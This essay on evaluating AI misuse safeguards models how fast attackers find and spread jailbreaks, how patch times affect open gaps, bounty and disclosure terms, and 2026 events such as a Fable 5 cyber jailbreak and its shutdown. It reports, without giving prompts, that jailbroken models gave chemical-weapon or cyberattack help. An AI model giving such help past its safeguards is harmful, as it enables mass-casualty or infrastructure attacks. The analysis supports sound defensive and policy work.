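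The developer next needs to know whether that much effort would deter attackers. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to estimate how much harm the AI system adds, based on the number of attempts a year, the harm from each success, the chance of success after a given number of hours, and the hours attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs. A stage that takes 100 hours with an unprotected AI system takes 160 if the attacker also spends 60 hours evading safeguards.

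As an invented example, suppose there are 100 attempts a year. In 90 of them the attacker gives up after 200 hours, and in the other ten after 1,000 hours. The safeguards double the time everything takes.

| | Chance of success in 200 hours | Chance of success in 1,000 hours | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 0% | 1% | 0.10 |
| AI system without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 1.90 |
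| AI system with safeguards | 0.2% | 4% | 0.58 |

In what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, safeguards reduce the number of successes the system adds from 1.8 to 0.48 a year. If half of the attackers were willing to spend 1,000 hours, the same safeguards would leave 1.6 added successes a year, more than three times as many. Nobody can observe attackers' patience directly, so the developer has to rely on specialists' estimates.

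After release, testers keep searching for months for ways past the safeguards, including methods that other people post or sell. If the estimated harm is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, harm took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. But the one-month deadline is only a placeholder, and the simulation covers only attackers who need at least two weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harm that someone could cause much faster, and say that such a safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm.

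The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. According to the break-even rule, a published jailbreak should attract newcomers by making attempts easier. If it does, the harm would pass the limit sooner.

### A larger pool of attackers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* cover similar ground in a more general form. They ask a developer to take five steps:

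1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including any that control who has access and any that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

These steps set no minimum number of testing hours, so a developer could complete all five and still test too little. Their main advantage over a single test before release is the reassessment, because conditions change once the public has access. Clymer and colleagues, citing the AI Security Institute's principles, warn that safeguards may become less effective "as the pool of adversaries grows". The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also predicts that the number of people trying to evade safeguards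 will increase during deployment. Neither source gives a figure for the growth, but a developer can roughly estimate its effect.

### A worked release estimate

Suppose 30 testers spend 40 hours each on a safeguard, 1,200 hours in total, and find one break, meaning a method that reliably gets forbidden help. After release, 60,000 users each spend ten minutes a week trying to get past the same safeguard, which adds up to 10,000 hours a week. They match the testers' total effort within about 20 hours of release. If they are as effective as the testers, they will find about 8 breaks a week.

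The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single event. The 95% range for the true average number of breaks in a test of this size is 0.025 to 5.6. At the low end, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding one or more breaks, and at the high end, a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Multiplying the range by 10,000/1,200 gives between 0.2 and 46 breaks a week. If the testers had found no breaks, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 25 a week.

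Casual users will probably be less effective than paid testers. If they are a tenth as effective per hour, they will find about 0.8 breaks a week, with a range of 0.02 to 4.6.

Hours also don't always add up in this way. If finding a break takes at least five hours of continuous work, 60,000 people who stop after ten minutes will find none, but 250 specialists who work 40 hours each might find several, even though both groups spend 10,000 hours in total. A developer therefore needs some idea of how long individual users keep trying, which it could get from earlier versions of its service.

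### How long the gaps stay open

The harm a gap can do depends partly on how long it takes to patch. The average number of gaps open at once is the number found per day times the number of days each stays open. The table compares patch times of 3 and 30 days, assuming users find separate gaps at a steady rate. The percentages are the chance that at least one gap is open at a given moment.

| Breaks found per week | Gaps open with a 3-day patch time | Gaps open with a 30-day patch time |
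|---|---|---|
| 8.3 (as effective as testers) | 3.6 (97%) | 36 (over 99.9%) |
| 0.83 (a tenth as effective) | 0.36 (30%) | 3.6 (97%) |
| 0.21 (low end of the first estimate) | 0.09 (9%) | 0.9 (60%) |

In this calculation, cutting patch time tenfold lowers the average number of open gaps as much as making the safeguard ten times harder to break. But an attacker who can switch from one open gap to the next can do nearly as much with 3.6 gaps as with 36. Against that attacker, the developer gains most by getting the average well below one.

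Patch time also includes the time before the developer notices the gap. If engineers need three days to fix a gap but learn of it only after 27 days, the patch time is 30 days. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its models every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers have flagged or that people have reported or posted, so the updates don't address methods that nobody has noticed.

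Patching delays matter more when people copy methods from each other. Suppose one person uses a method on the first day and the number of daily users doubles every five days. Counting one use per person per day, people use the method about 3.5 times if the patch takes 3 days and about 424 times if it takes 30. Taking ten times as long to patch therefore allows about 120 times as many uses. Real copying can be slower, as with the jailbreak prompts that took months to spread beyond Discord.

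### What a developer should report

The figure of one break per 1,200 hours omits most of the information these calculations require, so a useful test report would include at least seven measures.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Effort to first break | Hours until each tester's first success, including testers who never had one |
| Spread between testers | Each person's results, skills and tools |
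| Collective success | Share of harmful goals that at least one tester achieved, with the number of testers and hours |
| Transfer | How often breaks found on other models work on this one, and the reverse |
| Copying speed | Time that a newcomer needs to repeat a known break |
| False positives | Share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks, and of legitimate tasks that fail as a result |
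| Patch time | Time to notice a gap and time to fix it |

The effort needed to break a safeguard for the first time is easy to misreport. If one tester succeeds after 25 hours and 29 others find nothing in 40 hours each, the average time among successful testers is 25 hours, which ignores the other 29. A developer can record each of their times as "more than 40 hours", as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

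How breaks are distributed among testers matters because a small minority of people may be responsible for them. Suppose two 30-person teams each find six breaks in 1,200 hours. In the first team, six people find one break each. In the second, a single specialist finds all six, so the developer learns mainly that about one tester in 30 can break the safeguard. If those 30 testers were a random sample, the 95% range for the share of such people in the population would run from under 0.1% to about 17%. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

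To measure copying speed, a developer could describe a jailbreak to people who had not found it and time how long they take to reproduce it. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for patching. When one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations and gives them to other testers. The developer can then see how well its patching works without waiting for more people to find jailbreaks independently. The experiment needs strict confidentiality because each extra participant could leak the method.

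Transfer of breaks between models matters because attackers can practise on other companies' models, so a developer's logs understate the attackers' effort. A developer can measure transfer only with breaks it knows about, and other companies may be reluctant to share theirs.

### Test designs and their costs

Most tests give people a list of goals, whereas users choose their own. A developer can bring a test closer to real use by paying testers for any serious harmful result, including kinds that its specialists didn't expect. These results take a long time to grade. If 30 testers each submit ten different results and an expert needs two hours to judge each one, grading takes 600 hours, half as long as the test itself. Results are also harder to compare between versions when testers pursue different goals. A developer could keep a fixed set of requests for comparison and spend part of the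 budget on goals that testers choose.

Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and to more later. It limits the damage from an early break, but a small stage may reveal little. In the example above, releasing the system to 1% of users would bring 100 hours of attempts a week. Even if those users were as effective as testers, they would have only about a 28% chance of finding a break in a month. A stage open only to trusted organisations would probably produce fewer breaks, because their staff have little reason to attack the system. Staging also delays access for everyone who could have used the system for something worthwhile.

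The feedback testers get on their submissions can make a test too easy or too hard. Clymer and colleagues describe three options. The most realistic is to keep the correct answers from testers and penalise wrong submissions, since a real attacker who follows bad instructions loses time. A more generous option lets testers resubmit without penalty, at most once every five minutes. The most generous also tells them what a correct answer would contain. Clymer and colleagues chose the middle option, which probably makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. Underestimating a safeguard is safer than overestimating it, but it can lead a developer to block more legitimate requests than necessary.

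A developer can also limit feedback in the public service, for example by giving the same refusal whatever triggered it. This slows attackers down, but honest users whose harmless requests are refused also won't know what to change.

Identity checks strengthen bans and let a developer give qualified people more access than the public. AISI classes such arrangements as access safeguards. The checks take users' time, reduce their privacy, and exclude some people who lack the right documents or institutional affiliation. Someone who steals or rents a verified account gets past them, so a ban test that includes only honest ways of opening an account will overstate how well the checks work.

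Bounties bring in new people and pay them only for results. OpenAI has a public bounty programme for reports of misuse that falls outside the usual definition of a security flaw, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. But the terms of a bounty can keep people away or hide what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks bind participants to secrecy even after the jailbreak is fixed. The companies also grade reports by rules that participants can't see, and have a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is.

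In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that its model had given clear guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend year-round programmes instead of windows of a month or two, and secrecy that ends once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They also recommend an independent body to receive reports and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each company takes to fix them. Some secrecy is still necessary because publishing a method too early also helps attackers.

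Outside testing creates security risks, because someone could steal or leak information from any organisation that has deep access to the model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends giving outsiders only the access and data they need, for a limited time. However, testers may miss weaknesses if their access is too limited.

### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

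Spammers and video farms need many successes, so they are imperfect models for the few people who want help with a catastrophe and may need only one. An estimate of 10,000 hours a week would be far too high for those people alone.

Clymer and colleagues point out that dangerous users can also use jailbreaks that harmless users have found and shared. The relevant jailbreaking effort therefore includes curious users and anyone who sells access. It excludes people whose methods never reach a dangerous user, but nobody has a good estimate of the proportion of such people.

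Defenders also learn from large numbers of attempts, as Hotmail did when it retrained its filters on fresh spam. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Suppose each patch in the worked example also removes a tenth of the remaining risk. After 20 patches, or about eight weeks, users would find one break a week instead of eight. Defenders gain less if attackers keep their methods private or each new model brings new weaknesses.

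Fast patches don't help much when a single break can cause irreversible harm. Suppose users find 8.3 breaks a week, or about 430 a year, and one finder in 10,000 is willing and able to use the break to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 4% a year, even if the company patches each break an hour after its first use, as long as the attacker needs only that hour. If users find a tenth as many breaks, the chance is about 0.4%, which may still be unacceptable. Faster patches would reduce only the added risk from people who copy a break.

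A patch can still prevent harm that requires weeks of continued help, as in the attempts Clymer and colleagues model. For harm that takes only one conversation, the developer has to rely on other measures, such as restricting the dangerous ability to vetted users, trying to keep the knowledge out of the model or postponing the release. Clymer and colleagues warn that current methods for removing knowledge after training are fragile. Leaving it out of the training data may also be ineffective, because much dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses. Measures outside the AI system, such as strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, can reduce the damage if every safeguard fails.

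### What developers did in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer restrictions, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered when Fable's safeguards triggered. The company set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the safeguards were right to stop, so it is not the false positive rate.

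Within days of the launch, the US government shut down access to Fable 5 after reports of a narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The model returned about three weeks after its launch. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This case shows why a developer should report separately how long a gap was usable and how long the repair took. The shutdown ended public use of the technique long before the new classifier was deployed, but it also cut off every legitimate user. Even with a 99% block rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

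Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, and can also tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praised this but noted that the programme pays nothing and that Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remained closed. They attributed the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk.

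In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so preventing that misuse depends heavily on the safeguards. Because the model was also better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. They still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, and the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The strength of that last finding depends on how many people looked for one, how long they spent and how skilled they were.

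Since the public and restricted forms are the same model, a difference in their test scores can show the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Unlike a count of how often the safeguards trigger, this difference measures lost work directly. The post also reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the weaker model that takes over when the safeguards trigger. If so, switching to the weaker model limited how much an attacker could gain, but that model needed testing as well.

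Anthropic kept the two-level arrangement in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version through recently expanded verification programmes.

OpenAI also tests jailbreaks before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static attacks and on attacks that develop over several messages. Attacks over several messages are closer to what a persistent user does. Attackers who adapted to their target broke many defences that had withstood fixed lists of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers the model's dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

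Capability tests and safeguard tests measure different things. The AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into a simulated company network. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results therefore don't reflect performance in public use. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, such a test helps estimate what an attacker could do without safeguards, but not how long the attacker would need to get past them.

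### Outside evaluators and proposed rules

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends giving evaluators access like an employee's, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, misses risks that arise during development or depend on a company's procedures. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. Both papers mainly concern companies' internal use of AI, but evaluators with this access could also check how long patches take and see attacks that never become public.

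OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish system cards and a framework for evaluating catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic proposed adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

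In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. The first three bear most directly on safeguards. Under the proposal, as reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training an advanced model or used one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for risks including biology and cybersecurity, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei argued that voluntary measures are not enough because one company's defection could endanger the public.

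Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation Congress passed. He also stressed the need for AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Licensed testers would need that expertise to challenge a company's account of its own safeguards.

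Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a licence would not guarantee a good test. Even a good test before release would cover only a small part of the effort that users later put into getting past the safeguard. Mandatory testing would control that risk better if developers also had to repeat the tests during deployment and report how long they take to patch flaws. The duty to disclose serious incidents would help less, because the harm may already have happened by then.
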